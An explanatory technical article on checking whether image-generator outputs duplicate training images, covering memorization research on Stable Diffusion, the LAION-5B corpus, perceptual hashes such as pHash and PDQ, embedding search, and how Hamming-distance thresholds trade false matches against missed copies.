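# Checking whether images duplicate training data with perceptual hashes and embedding search

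## What counts as a duplicate, and what does a check involve?

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. It is trained on a large collection of pictures and their captions, called its corpus. Most outputs match no single training picture closely, but a few are near-copies. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion, a publicly released generator, with the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz and got a portrait almost indistinguishable from her profile photograph on Wikipedia. The photograph is in Stable Diffusion's corpus, with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz".

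Anyone who sees the two portraits side by side will accept the match. Finding the pair is harder, because the corpus held 160 million images. The researchers began with captions of pictures that occur many times in the corpus, since repeated pictures are far likelier to come back out, and ran each caption 500 times from different random starting points. A new composition seldom comes out the same way twice. Where at least ten of the 500 outputs nearly coincided, they flagged the group and compared it with the training pictures, pixel by pixel:

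$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two images as lists of *d* brightness values between 0 and 1. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, *d* is 786,432. The distance between the generated Lotz and the photograph was 0.031, so a typical value was off by about 3 per cent of the full range. Saving a picture as a fairly coarse JPEG shifts it by about 0.02 on average, so the generated image was only a little further from the original than a JPEG copy of that quality would be.

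Researchers call a model's ability to output such near-copies memorization. Two kinds of tools make it practical to search a whole corpus for them. A perceptual hash reduces an image to a short string of bits, so that images that look alike get similar strings. An embedding is a vector, a longer list of numbers, that a neural network assigns to an image so that images it treats as alike lie close together. Both can also be used to check whether a corpus already contains a picture found online.

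### The corpus behind the example

Outsiders could confirm the Lotz match because Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of a public dataset, LAION-5B. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe building the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted images with alternative text, the description that screen readers speak aloud, and scored each pair with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Dropping the poorly matched pairs removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates. Of the 5.85 billion pairs that remained, 2.32 billion have English text, 2.26 billion have text in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion have no clear language.

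LAION-5B contains links to images, not the images themselves, as LAION (2023), the non-profit organization behind the dataset, has stressed. Each record holds an identifier, a web address, the text, the image's height and width, and a few automatic scores. Searching the images requires either downloading them or using hashes and embeddings that someone else computed, such as the ready-made search indexes that Schuhmann and colleagues published. Downloading can fail because some links stop working. When Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, gathered the training images behind 500 prompts that triggered memorization in Stable Diffusion, two of the addresses no longer worked.

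LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) then released a cleaned subset, Re-LAION-5B, with 5,526,641,167 pairs. A search of the current release can therefore miss an image that an older model was trained on.

### From exact copy to shared style

*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) arranges stricter and looser kinds of duplicate images as nested sets. The innermost set holds exact duplicates, whose files match bit for bit. An ordinary file hash such as MD5, a fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the file changes, is enough to find them. LAION cleaned its dataset this way, comparing stored file and link hashes with lists from child-protection organizations and removing 2,236 links without opening any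 of them. Such a comparison would have missed a copy that someone had re-saved in another format.

The next category is near-duplicates, which are images that derive from one source picture and differ only by edits. These range from unnoticeable compression to heavy cropping, colour changes, or a phone screenshot in which the original fills one corner. Pictures of the same object or place from different cameras are less closely related, and pictures of the same kind of thing are less closely related still.

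This scheme was made for edited photographs and fits two kinds of generated image poorly. The first is the partial copy, in which a region or object from a training image appears in an otherwise different picture. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) found in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* that adding the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt made Stable Diffusion draw one sofa from its training data about 20 per cent of the time. The second is style similarity, in which the image shares a training image's palette, brushwork or texture but not its content.

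Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, treat copying as a spectrum from pixel-level duplication to stylistic mimicry. The cases in between are poorly defined. Earlier work used the term "template" copies for images that keep the general composition of a training picture and vary some details, but Di and colleagues object that nobody has defined this category rigorously. They also think it groups together cases that differ greatly in seriousness, since a repeated background pattern does little harm while a copyrighted figure in a small part of the frame may matter a great deal. Their method compares foreground and background separately.

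### Three published definitions

To count copies, researchers have to draw a line somewhere on this range, and three influential groups have drawn it in different places.

Nasr and colleagues use the pixel distance. They count a training image as extracted if some procedure that does not receive the image as input can make the model output a picture within a set distance of it, mostly 0.15. Without the condition on the input, a program that simply returned its input would pass. They also track how many near-duplicates of the image the corpus holds, since reproducing a picture that occurs thousands of times is less surprising than reproducing one that occurs once. They call the definition conservative. For example, when they prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognizable one, but the output did not count because the four nearest training images were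 all more than 0.3 away.

Somepalli and colleagues count an output as replicating content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image. They ignore small variations that developers introduce on purpose during training, such as flips and crops. They chose objects because intellectual-property disputes are likely to be about objects, and they left out style as too subjective. They concede that the degree of likeness needed is also subjective, and they give examples instead of a fixed cut-off.

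The third definition comes from content moderation, where platforms look for re-uploads of banned pictures. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) count two images as copies if and only if they come from the same two-dimensional source image. They also introduced SSCD, a network that gives edited copies of an image nearly the same embedding. Much of the later work on image generators relies on SSCD.

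These definitions give different answers in ordinary cases. A tight crop of a photograph comes from the same source but can be far from the original in pixel distance, while two photographers' unrelated shots of an empty blue sky can be very close. Somepalli and colleagues count the recurring sofa as a copy, but a whole-image distance could easily miss it because everything around the sofa is new. The common-source definition is clearest for photographs, where someone opened a file and edited it. A generator doesn't open a file when it makes an image, so the investigator has to infer from likeness that the output descends from a source picture. The other two definitions are attempts to set how much likeness justifies that inference.

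### The steps of a check

A check follows much the same steps whichever definition of a duplicate is used. The investigator first represents every image in a compact form, either a hash or an embedding. To find repeated images in the corpus, Nasr and colleagues replaced each image's 786,432 values with a CLIP embedding of 512, which cut the computation for each comparison by a factor of more than 1,500. The investigator then searches the corpus for the query's nearest neighbours, either exhaustively or through an index, a compressed data structure that makes the search faster but usually misses some neighbours.

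Every picture has a nearest neighbour, even if the two look nothing alike, so the search needs a threshold, the distance or similarity at which a pair counts as a match. Douze and colleagues point out that this makes detection a different task from ordinary image retrieval. A search engine just has to put the best results first for each query, but a threshold works only if a given score means the same thing for every query.

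A small pixel distance often does not indicate a copy. Nasr and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and found that a strict pixel threshold of 0.05 returned almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes. One sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A real copy was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. The researchers therefore changed their measure to account for how unusual the distance was for that picture.

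Finally, a program or a person inspects the candidates. Pizzi and colleagues describe systems in which a second program compares local details of the shortlisted pairs, while in research on generators a person usually looks at them. This step is needed because a high similarity score doesn't always indicate copying. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that some generated images scored high on SSCD merely because their texture was simple.

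Somepalli and colleagues ran the whole sequence on Stable Diffusion. They generated pictures from 9,000 captions, computed features for them, and searched 12 million training images. About 170 outputs, or 1.88 per cent, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5, and the team checked these for copies by eye. Some repeated a whole scene with one painting swapped, and others repeated only the background. The search covered less than 0.6 per cent of the training data, so it could miss copies. For example, the generator also produced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but outside the part they had searched.

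### Why most flags can be false

A check's performance is measured by precision, the share of flagged images that are real matches, and recall, the share of real matches that the check flags. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common copies are among the images checked. Suppose a generator has produced a million pictures, 100 of which are copies, and a check flags 90 of the copies and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other pictures. The wrong flags number about 1,000, so roughly eleven of every twelve flagged pictures are not copies.

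| Copies per million outputs | False-alarm rate | Copies flagged (recall) | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 (90%) | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 (90%) | about 900 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 60 (60%) | about 10 | 86% |

The top two rows describe the same check on different material. In the bottom row, the investigator has tightened the threshold, so the check misses a third of the copies it used to find but makes almost no false flags. Operators of large systems make the same tradeoff. Douze and colleagues, half of whom worked at Facebook, write that copy detection normally runs at high precision and low recall because most of the images checked have no match.

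Chen and colleagues assembled a test set of roughly 25 exact copies, 200 style copies and 1,000 unrelated pairs. They could find only about 25 exact copies because modern models rarely produce them. Even so, nearly a fifth of the pairs involve some kind of copying, far more than in a batch of ordinary outputs, so precision measured on such a set will not carry over to the batch.

A threshold that works well on a sample can be useless on the full corpus, because false matches increase with the number of images compared. If two unrelated images have a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, about one query in 80 would falsely match at least one of 12 million training images. Against the 2.32 billion English image-text pairs of LAION-5B, the average query would have more than two false matches.

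A check can still find rare duplicates if its score separates them well from other images. Nasr and colleagues ranked their flagged groups by how closely the repeated outputs matched one another, and from 175 million generated images they identified 50 memorized ones before the first false positive.

### Membership and influence

Many companies do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. They can still study a model's behaviour to infer whether it trained on a given image, which is called membership inference. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reword an image's caption in several ways, generate images from each version, and measure how close the results stay to the original image. They expect the results to stay closer if the model trained on that image. On several versions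 of Stable Diffusion, a training image scored higher than an outside image about 66 or 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of outside images, the method caught 14 to 18 per cent of the training images. Membership inference does not establish copying because, as Somepalli and colleagues note, a model's behaviour may show that it trained on an image it never reproduces.

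Influence is separate from duplication. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the influential images as those without which the model could no longer generate the output. Testing this directly means deleting the suspected images, retraining from scratch and trying the prompt again. Wang and colleagues did this for a model trained on about 100,000 images, but it was not feasible for Stable Diffusion. Visual similarity was a poor guide to influence, and before any tuning, image embeddings predicted it less well than caption embeddings did. Wang and colleagues used visual similarity to shortlist 10,000 candidates for each output, then ranked them with a slower method that makes the model unlearn the output and records which training images it then reconstructs less well.

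## How does a perceptual hash reduce an image to a short code?

A cryptographic file hash such as MD5 is designed to scramble its output when the file changes even slightly. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, calls this the avalanche effect. Two different cryptographic hashes therefore don't show how similar the files are. By contrast, the Hamming distance between two perceptual hashes, which is the number of positions at which they differ, is a rough measure of how different the images look.

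Police forces have a practical reason to want a hash that still matches an image after small changes. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test of hashes on Australian police data, describe how abuse images gain watermarks or change from JPEG to PNG as offenders share them. An officer has to look at each altered copy that MD5 misses.

### From a picture to 64 bits

The best-known perceptual hash outside commercial products is pHash. *Implementation and Benchmarking of Perceptual Image Hash Functions* (Zauner, 2010) describes how the original software works. It first converts the image to greyscale, so a recoloured copy keeps its hash as long as every area stays equally light. It then smooths the image by replacing each pixel with the mean of the 7 by 7 square around it, and shrinks the result to 32 by 32 pixels whatever the original proportions, leaving 1,024 brightness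 values.

The next step is a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 1,024 values as 1,024 coefficients, each measuring how strongly one wave pattern is present in the picture. With *I(x, y)* as the brightness at column *x* and row *y*, and *N* = 32, the coefficient for the pattern (*u*, *v*) is

$$C(u,v)=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} I(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{2N}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{2N}$$

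The two cosines describe a pattern of light and dark with *u* half-waves across the picture and *v* half-waves down it. The formula multiplies each pixel by the pattern's value at that spot and adds up the products. A large positive result means the picture tends to be bright where the pattern is bright, a large negative one means it tends to be dark there, and a result near zero means the two are unrelated. *C*(1, 0) compares the left half of the picture with the right half, and *C*(2, 0) compares the two sides with the middle. *C*(0, 0) has no waves, so it adds up the brightness.

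Coefficients with small *u* and *v* are the low frequencies and describe the broad layout, while those with large *u* and *v* describe fine detail. Most of the information in a typical photograph is in the low frequencies. pHash keeps only the 64 coefficients with *u* and *v* from 1 to 8. It finds their median, writes 1 for each coefficient at or above it and 0 for each one below, and joins the 64 bits row by row.

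Each bit records whether a coefficient was above or below the median, but not by how much. Mild compression or noise can therefore flip only the bits whose coefficients were close to the median. Half of the coefficients lie above the median, so a pHash normally contains exactly 32 ones and 32 zeros. Two such hashes always differ in an even number of bits, because each change from 0 to 1 must be matched by a change from 1 to 0.

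The result takes up eight bytes. Hashes for all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B would fill about 47 gigabytes, less than many phones hold.

### Why two programs can give different hashes

Several programs called pHash differ in their details. The Jscatter package for Python, whose code descends from the popular ImageHash library, skips the smoothing and takes the coefficients from 0 to 7 instead of 1 to 8. The two blocks share only 49 coefficients, which appear at different positions in the string.

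Jscatter's hash has 63 informative bits because its block includes *C*(0, 0), whose bit is always 1. Brightness is never negative and a cosine never exceeds 1, so no other coefficient can be larger than *C*(0, 0), and it always lies above the median. The documentation for *Image::PHash*, a Perl version of the hash on MetaCPAN, also notes that this bit is always 1.

The original software leaves out the whole first row and column, which also has a drawback. A sky that darkens evenly from top to bottom doesn't vary from left to right, so every coefficient with *u* of 1 or more is zero. All 64 retained coefficients, and therefore the hash, then contain only noise. Jscatter's block would capture the gradient in its first column.

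Image::PHash compares the coefficients with their mean by default, and its author reports that the original pHash gives distances about 50 per cent larger on average. Changing the library that shrinks the image can also alter the bits. Anyone checking a picture against someone else's list of hashes therefore needs the same program and settings, or the distances mean little.

### Brightness, contrast and mirror images

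The formula can predict which edits will change a pHash. For example, adding a constant *b* to every pixel adds *b* times the sum of the pattern's values to each coefficient. That sum is zero for every pattern except (0, 0), because the light and dark parts of the waves cancel. Only *C*(0, 0) changes, and it is either outside the block or safely above the median, so no bit changes.

Brightening an image can change its hash if the program keeps *C*(0, 0) and includes it in the mean used as the threshold. With the scaling used here, making the picture 20 levels brighter raises *C*(0, 0) by 1,280 and the mean of the 64 coefficients by 20. Any other coefficient that was above the old mean by less than 20 then has its bit change from 1 to 0.

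A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from some fixed grey by a factor *a*. This also multiplies the block's median and every coefficient except *C*(0, 0) by *a*. If *a* is positive, each coefficient stays on the same side of the median and the hash is unchanged. If *a* is negative, the picture becomes a photographic negative and the order of the coefficients reverses. All 64 bits then invert, which is the largest possible difference between two hashes, even though a viewer would still recognize the picture.

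Both results assume that the edit treats every pixel alike. Brightening a photograph that is already close to white pushes some pixels to the maximum value, which erases the differences between them. A tone curve that brightens shadows more than highlights also breaks the assumption, although the hash may still change little.

Mirroring the picture from left to right moves the pixel in column *x* to column *N* − 1 − *x*. The cosine at the new position is

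$$\cos\frac{(2(N-1-x)+1)u\pi}{2N}=\cos\left(u\pi-\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{2N}\right)=(-1)^u\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{2N}$$

Mirroring an image left to right doesn't change the coefficient of a pattern with an even number of half-waves across, because the pattern looks the same in a mirror. A pattern with an odd number swaps light and dark, which multiplies its coefficient by −1. Four of the eight columns in the block are odd, so 32 of the 64 coefficients change sign. The median usually lies close to zero, so nearly all of those 32 bits invert, about as many as differ on average between two unrelated pictures.

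McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, tested this on 250,000 photographs from Flickr. On average, an image and its mirrored copy differed in 49 per cent of their pHash bits, the same as two unrelated photographs. The distances for mirrored copies varied only about half as much as those for unrelated photographs. This fits the derivation, because a flip inverts a nearly fixed set of bits, while unrelated images agree or disagree on each bit roughly by chance.

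### A worked example

A smaller hash makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a program keeps a 4 by 4 block of coefficients:

| | *u* = 1 | *u* = 2 | *u* = 3 | *u* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1 | 52 | −31 | 18 | 9 |
| *v* = 2 | −44 | 27 | −12 | 6 |
| *v* = 3 | 21 | −15 | −8 | 11 |
| *v* = 4 | −19 | −5 | 14 | −3 |

The two middle values of the sixteen are −3 and 6, so the median is 1.5. Read row by row, the hash is 1011 0101 1001 0010.

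| Edit | Effect on the coefficients | New median | New hash | Bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast halved | all halved | 0.75 | 1011 0101 1001 0010 | 0 |
| Recompression | −3 becomes 7 | 6.5 | 1011 0100 1001 0011 | 2 |
| Mirror flip | columns 1 and 3 change sign | 1.5 | 0001 1111 0011 1000 | 8 |
| Negative | all change sign | −1.5 | 0100 1010 0110 1101 | 16 |

In the recompression row, I assume that only one coefficient changed. It rose above the median, which raised the median past another coefficient, the 6, and changed that coefficient's bit from 1 to 0. Two bits changed in total, so the distance is 2.

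Mirroring a picture changes only the signs of its coefficients, so a program can compute the mirrored picture's hash from the coefficients it already has. Image::PHash offers this as an option. It also has a setting that gives a picture and its mirror image the same hash, which loses about two bits of information.

### Crops and rotations

Cropping has no such remedy, because the program stretches what is left to fill the 32 by 32 grid. This shifts almost everything in the picture against the wave patterns and changes every coefficient. Trimming 5 per cent from each side moves the content at the new edge by 1.6 pixels on the grid, and content nearer the centre by less. A shift of 1.6 pixels has little effect on the pattern with one half-wave across, which repeats every 64 pixels, because it is only a fortieth of a cycle. For the pattern with eight half-waves, which repeats every 8 pixels,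 it is a fifth of a cycle. A light crop therefore tends to change the bits for finer patterns first, and a heavy one can change any of them. McKeown and Buchanan found that a 5 per cent crop typically changed 10 of the 64 bits.

A small rotation does similar damage. Turning a picture by 5 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about 1.4 pixels on the grid, nearly as far as the 5 per cent crop does. pHash's own notes, *Design & Validation*, list small rotations, blurring and compression among the edits the hash tolerates. A quarter turn is easier to handle than a rotation of 20 degrees, because it only swaps *u* with *v* and changes the signs of some coefficients.

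According to the notes, the hash also cannot measure similarity of meaning. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but similar photographs of two different hamburgers may.

### Average, difference and wavelet hashes

Other hashes also shrink the picture, compute some numbers and turn each into a bit. They differ mainly in the numbers they compare.

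| Hash | A bit is 1 when | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Average hash | a pixel of the 8 by 8 picture is brighter than the mean | 64 bits |
| Difference hash | a pixel of the 9 by 8 picture is brighter than its right-hand neighbour | 64 bits |
| pHash | a cosine coefficient is at or above the median | 64 bits |
| Wavelet hash | a wavelet coefficient is above the average | 64 bits |
| PDQ | a cosine coefficient is above the median | 256 bits |

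Suppose someone pastes a white sticker over one corner of a photograph. The average hash changes under the sticker, and because the sticker raises the mean, bits elsewhere can change from 1 to 0. The difference hash compares only neighbouring pixels, so it changes only in and around the corner. In pHash, every coefficient is a sum over the whole picture, so all of them shift a little. A wavelet is a short step from light to dark that covers only one patch, so most wavelet coefficients are unaffected. Ofcom therefore expects the wavelet hash to be more robust to an opaque logo, and pHash to be more robust to faint noise spread over the whole image.

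Ofcom ranks the average hash as the fastest and least robust of the simple methods, followed by the difference hash and then pHash. The speed difference matters less than the ranking suggests because most of the time goes on opening and shrinking the image files, which all of these hashes require. In Image::PHash's benchmarks, one core of a 2015 laptop computed more than 18,000 hashes a second when the small greyscale picture was ready. Starting from 800 by 600 JPEG files, a newer machine computed between 131 and 547 a second, depending on the image library.

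Programmers often use the simple hashes to find duplicates in image collections. Hoyt (2017), in *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python*, describes how the travel company Jetsetter used a difference hash to keep out duplicate photographs that its suppliers uploaded semi-automatically. Jetsetter's hash shrinks each picture to 9 by 9 pixels and compares pixels with their neighbours to the right and below, which gives 128 bits. The ImageHash library contains average, difference, cosine and wavelet hashes. According to PyPI's *ImageHash* page, a tool from Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual exploitation, builds on the library's code.

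### PDQ

Facebook began developing PDQ, a perceptual hash, in 2015 to detect child abuse images and released the code in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits pHash as an inspiration, although the company's engineers wrote PDQ from scratch. A Go version documented on pkg.go.dev shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to greyscale, and smooths it down to 64 by 64. A cosine transform then produces a 16 by 16 block, and comparing each of its 256 values with their median gives one bit of the code.

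PDQ's longer hash separates unrelated pictures more reliably than pHash's, because the share of bits that differ between two such pictures stays closer to one half when there are more bits. But PDQ is more sensitive to cropping. Its finest patterns have about 16 half-waves across the picture, so a 5 per cent crop shifts the content at the edge by two-fifths of a cycle. McKeown and Buchanan found that such a crop typically changed 84 of PDQ's 256 bits, or a third, compared with a sixth for pHash.

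PDQ also returns a quality score, which roughly measures how much detail the picture contains. A low score indicates a nearly uniform picture, such as a clear sky, in which all the coefficients are close to zero and compression noise can decide which side of the median they fall on. The Go version treats a hash as reliable by default only if it scores at least 50, and another Go package gives the scale as 0 to 100. For flips and quarter turns, the Python package *pdqhash* can return the hashes of all eight orientations in one pass. Dalins and colleagues warn that searching with the extra hashes slows queries and produces more false matches.

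An organization can share a hash without sharing the picture, which matters when the picture is illegal or private. Facebook removes terrorist propaganda, hashes it and can pass the hashes to other companies. StopNCII, a British service for people whose intimate images others might spread, computes a PDQ hash on the person's own device and uploads only the hash. According to Ofcom, Facebook and Instagram were searching their platforms for matches in 2022.

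### PhotoDNA and learned hashes

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known child abuse images, and Interpol's database of such images uses it. According to Ofcom, it divides a picture into squares and bases the hash on the approximate strength of the edges in each. Microsoft provides the code for free but requires a licence, and Dalins and colleagues say this largely limits its use to organizations that deal with such material. McKeown and Buchanan left PhotoDNA out of their tests because they could not readily obtain it. This limited access makes its weaknesses harder for outsiders to check than PDQ's.

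Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to turn the image into a vector, then converts the vector into 96 bits. Each bit records which side of a different plane through the origin the vector falls on. If the planes are chosen at random, two vectors θ degrees apart fall on opposite sides of a given plane with probability θ/180. The codes for vectors 10 degrees apart would therefore differ in about five of the 96 bits, and those for vectors at right angles in about 48.

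A neural network can be trained to tolerate edits that greatly change a hash based on a cosine transform. McKeown and Buchanan, who extracted NeuralHash from iPhone software, found that its hashes of an image and a mirrored copy differed in 28 per cent of their bits on average, far fewer than with pHash or PDQ. But such a hash depends on the network's training data, and its behaviour can't be predicted from a formula as pHash's can.

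## How small must a Hamming distance be to count as a match?

The right Hamming distance threshold depends on the hash, the edits the check should tolerate, and the number of images it searches.

### Published thresholds

Published thresholds for 64-bit hashes range at least from 2 bits to 22, the figure in pHash's own notes. Nguyen, Ofli and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Image Filtering on Social Networks Using Deep Learning and Perceptual Hashing*, allowed up to 10 differing bits when removing repeated pictures from tweets about earthquakes and storms. Jones and Oyen (2022), in *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine*, allowed 5 when testing whether search engines could find an uploaded picture. *Comparative Evaluation of Perceptual Hashing and Deep Embedding Methods* (2026) recommends a similarity of at least 0.93, which permits up to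 4 differing bits. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) allows only 2 when removing duplicates from image collections that include LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. For PDQ, which produces 256-bit hashes, Dalins and colleagues used a threshold of 30 bits.

| Threshold | Share of bits | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 64 | 34% | pHash | Plots of distances for distorted copies and for different images |
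| 10 of 64 | 16% | Nguyen and colleagues | Hand-checked pairs from 1,100 images |
| 5 of 64 | 8% | Jones and Oyen | An earlier recommendation by Neal Krawetz, a computer-forensics specialist |
| 4 of 64 | 6% | *Comparative Evaluation of Perceptual Hashing and Deep Embedding Methods* | Tests on photographs of objects and products |
| 2 of 64 | 3% | *Back into Plato's Cave* | Meant to tolerate minor changes such as recompression |
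| 30 of 256 | 12% | Dalins and colleagues | Recommendation by PDQ's developers |

Nguyen and colleagues drew 1,100 images at random from their disaster collection, computed the distance between every two of them, and labelled by hand every pair that differed by 20 bits or fewer. Pairs further apart looked clearly different. Accuracy stayed high up to 10 bits and then fell steeply, so they chose 10 as the threshold.

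Jones and Oyen had 154,191 thumbnails from four search engines, too many to inspect by eye, so they counted a thumbnail as correct if its hash was within 5 bits of the hash of the picture they had uploaded. They compared each thumbnail with only one picture, so accidental matches were unlikely. But the search engines had already picked out pictures that resembled the upload, so a different picture that looked similar could still match. Jones and Oyen therefore repeated the test with VisHash, a hash made for drawings and diagrams, which produces fewer false matches on such images.

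### The chance that unrelated images match

The effect of the threshold is easiest to see in a simple model where each bit has an even chance of matching between the hashes of two unrelated images, independently of the other bits. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) also assumes independent bits when it relates a hash threshold to a false-positive rate.

Two 64-bit hashes can agree or disagree in 2<sup>64</sup> patterns, about 18 billion billion, all equally likely under the model. The number of patterns with exactly *i* disagreements is the number of ways to choose *i* positions out of 64. The chance that two unrelated images differ in at most *t* bits is therefore

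$$P(d\le t)=\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{i=0}^{t}\binom{64}{i}$$

For *t* = 5, the sum is 1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 + 7,624,512 = 8,303,633. Dividing by 2<sup>64</sup> gives 4.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Multiplying this by the number of images in the corpus gives the expected number of accidental matches per query.

| Threshold | Chance that an unrelated pair matches | Expected matches per query among 1,000 images | Among 5.85 billion images |
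|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9 million billion | almost 0 | 0.0000007 |
| 5 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | almost 0 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 | 58 |
| 22 | 1 in 119 | 8 | 49 million |

A threshold of 10 is safe for a family album of 1,000 photographs, but against a corpus the size of LAION-5B it returns about 58 unrelated images per query, whether or not the corpus contains a copy. The threshold of 22 on pHash's page can separate a few dozen test pairs but is no use for searching, since even the album would produce about eight accidental matches per query.

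The model also accounts for much of what Nguyen and colleagues saw. Their 1,100 images form 604,450 pairs. Among that many unrelated pairs, the model predicts 0.006 accidental matches within 10 bits, about 2 within 14, 23 within 16 and 1,100 within 20. Accuracy was bound to collapse somewhere in that range, at a distance that depended on the sample size. With 100,000 images, the accidental matches would have appeared at smaller distances.

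Their choice still suited their purpose. Their system compared each new tweet's picture with the latest 100,000 hashes, so the expected number of accidental matches was 0.001 per picture. A false match did little harm, because it only kept one picture away from the people labelling damage. In a simulation with 6,000 images, the filter removed 1,178 as repeats, which would have saved about a fifth of the labelling budget.

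Deduplication needs a stricter threshold than a single search because it compares every image with every other. The 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B form about 17 billion billion pairs. Under the model, a threshold of 10 would link 171 billion unrelated pairs, a threshold of 5 would link 7.7 million, and a threshold of 2 about 1,900. This is a good reason to use a threshold as low as the one in *Back into Plato's Cave*, although a 2-bit threshold misses most visibly edited copies.

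### Why real images collide more often

The model is too optimistic, partly because the median cut-off gives a pHash 32 ones and 32 zeros, which ties its bits together. For two such hashes to differ in 2*j* places, *j* of the ones must become zeros and *j* of the zeros must become ones. The chance of a distance of at most 2*k* is then

$$P(d\le 2k)=\frac{1}{\binom{64}{32}}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{32}{j}^2$$

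pHash usually sets exactly half of its 64 bits to 1, because it compares each value with the median. At a threshold of 10, this raises the expected number of accidental matches in 5.85 billion images from 58, the figure for independent random bits, to 134. In versions of pHash with a brightness bit that never changes, it rises to about 226. The distance between two hashes with the same number of 1s is always even, so thresholds of 4 and 5 are equivalent.

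These corrections change the answer by a factor of two to four, but the fact that real pictures are not random has a much larger effect. Skies are light and at the top, products sit in the middle of white backgrounds, and passport photographs all have a head and shoulders in the same place. Images with the same layout have similar low-frequency coefficients, so they tend to get similar bits. Dalins and colleagues looked for this in PDQ by averaging each bit over collections of images. Some bits were 1 noticeably more often than others, particularly in the police images, and the pattern was smoother when they pooled several collections. A false-match rate measured on one kind of picture may therefore be wrong for another.

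McKeown and Buchanan measured the distances between unrelated photographs. They removed byte-identical files from the Flickr 1 Million dataset and compared each remaining image with 50 others chosen at random, for about 50 million pairs. pHash distances averaged 31.4 bits with a standard deviation of 4.2, close to the 32 and 4 expected if a coin toss decided whether each of the 64 bits differed.

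The agreement is weaker at the extremes, where match thresholds lie. The closest pair of 64-bit hashes differed in only 6 bits. If the bits were independent, a pair that close would turn up about once in 4,400 experiments of the same size. The closest PDQ pair differed in 10 of 256 bits, which would be practically impossible if each bit were a coin toss. Some of these pairs may be copies of the same image, since removing byte-identical files does not remove resized or re-saved copies.

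Some hashes give many unrelated images the same code. The wavelet hash gave 5,527 of the Flickr images one code, and a hash based on colour produced three codes that each covered more than 20,000 images. No threshold can separate unrelated images that share a code, because the distance between them is 0.

Shared borders and watermarks also make the hashes of unrelated images more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same 30-pixel black border around every picture, the average pHash distance between unrelated pictures fell from 31.4 bits to 27.4. A bell curve with that average and the measured spread would put roughly one unrelated pair in several thousand within 10 bits, compared with one in 100 million under the model. Adding the same watermark to every picture changed the average less, but at least one pair of different photographs then had identical pHashes. Memes, stock-photo previews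 and screenshots from one app share frames and logos in this way.

Product photographs are an even harder case. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) built a registry of 98,985 images from Amazon listings and searched it with pictures of products that were not in it, both unaltered and edited. They made 2.7 billion comparisons to find the threshold at which only one unrelated pair in 100 million would match. The coin-toss model puts that threshold at 10 bits, but with the 64-bit pHash even a threshold of 0 let through too many matches, because more than one unrelated pair in 100 million had identical hashes. This fits the accidental matches that *MONET* (2026) shows at a distance of 1, such as a shoe and a memory card, each centred on a white background.

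### How far ordinary edits move a hash

A threshold must also be high enough to catch altered copies. McKeown and Buchanan changed 250,000 of the Flickr photographs in seven ways and compared each version with its original. They enlarged pictures to 150 per cent, saved them as JPEGs at quality 30, made 96-pixel Windows thumbnails, added a logo and web address a tenth of the picture's height in the corner, cropped 5 per cent from every side, added the black border, and mirrored them. They tested several hashes, including Blockhash, which compares the average brightness of blocks of the picture and produces 256 bits.

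The table gives the average percentage of bits that differed.

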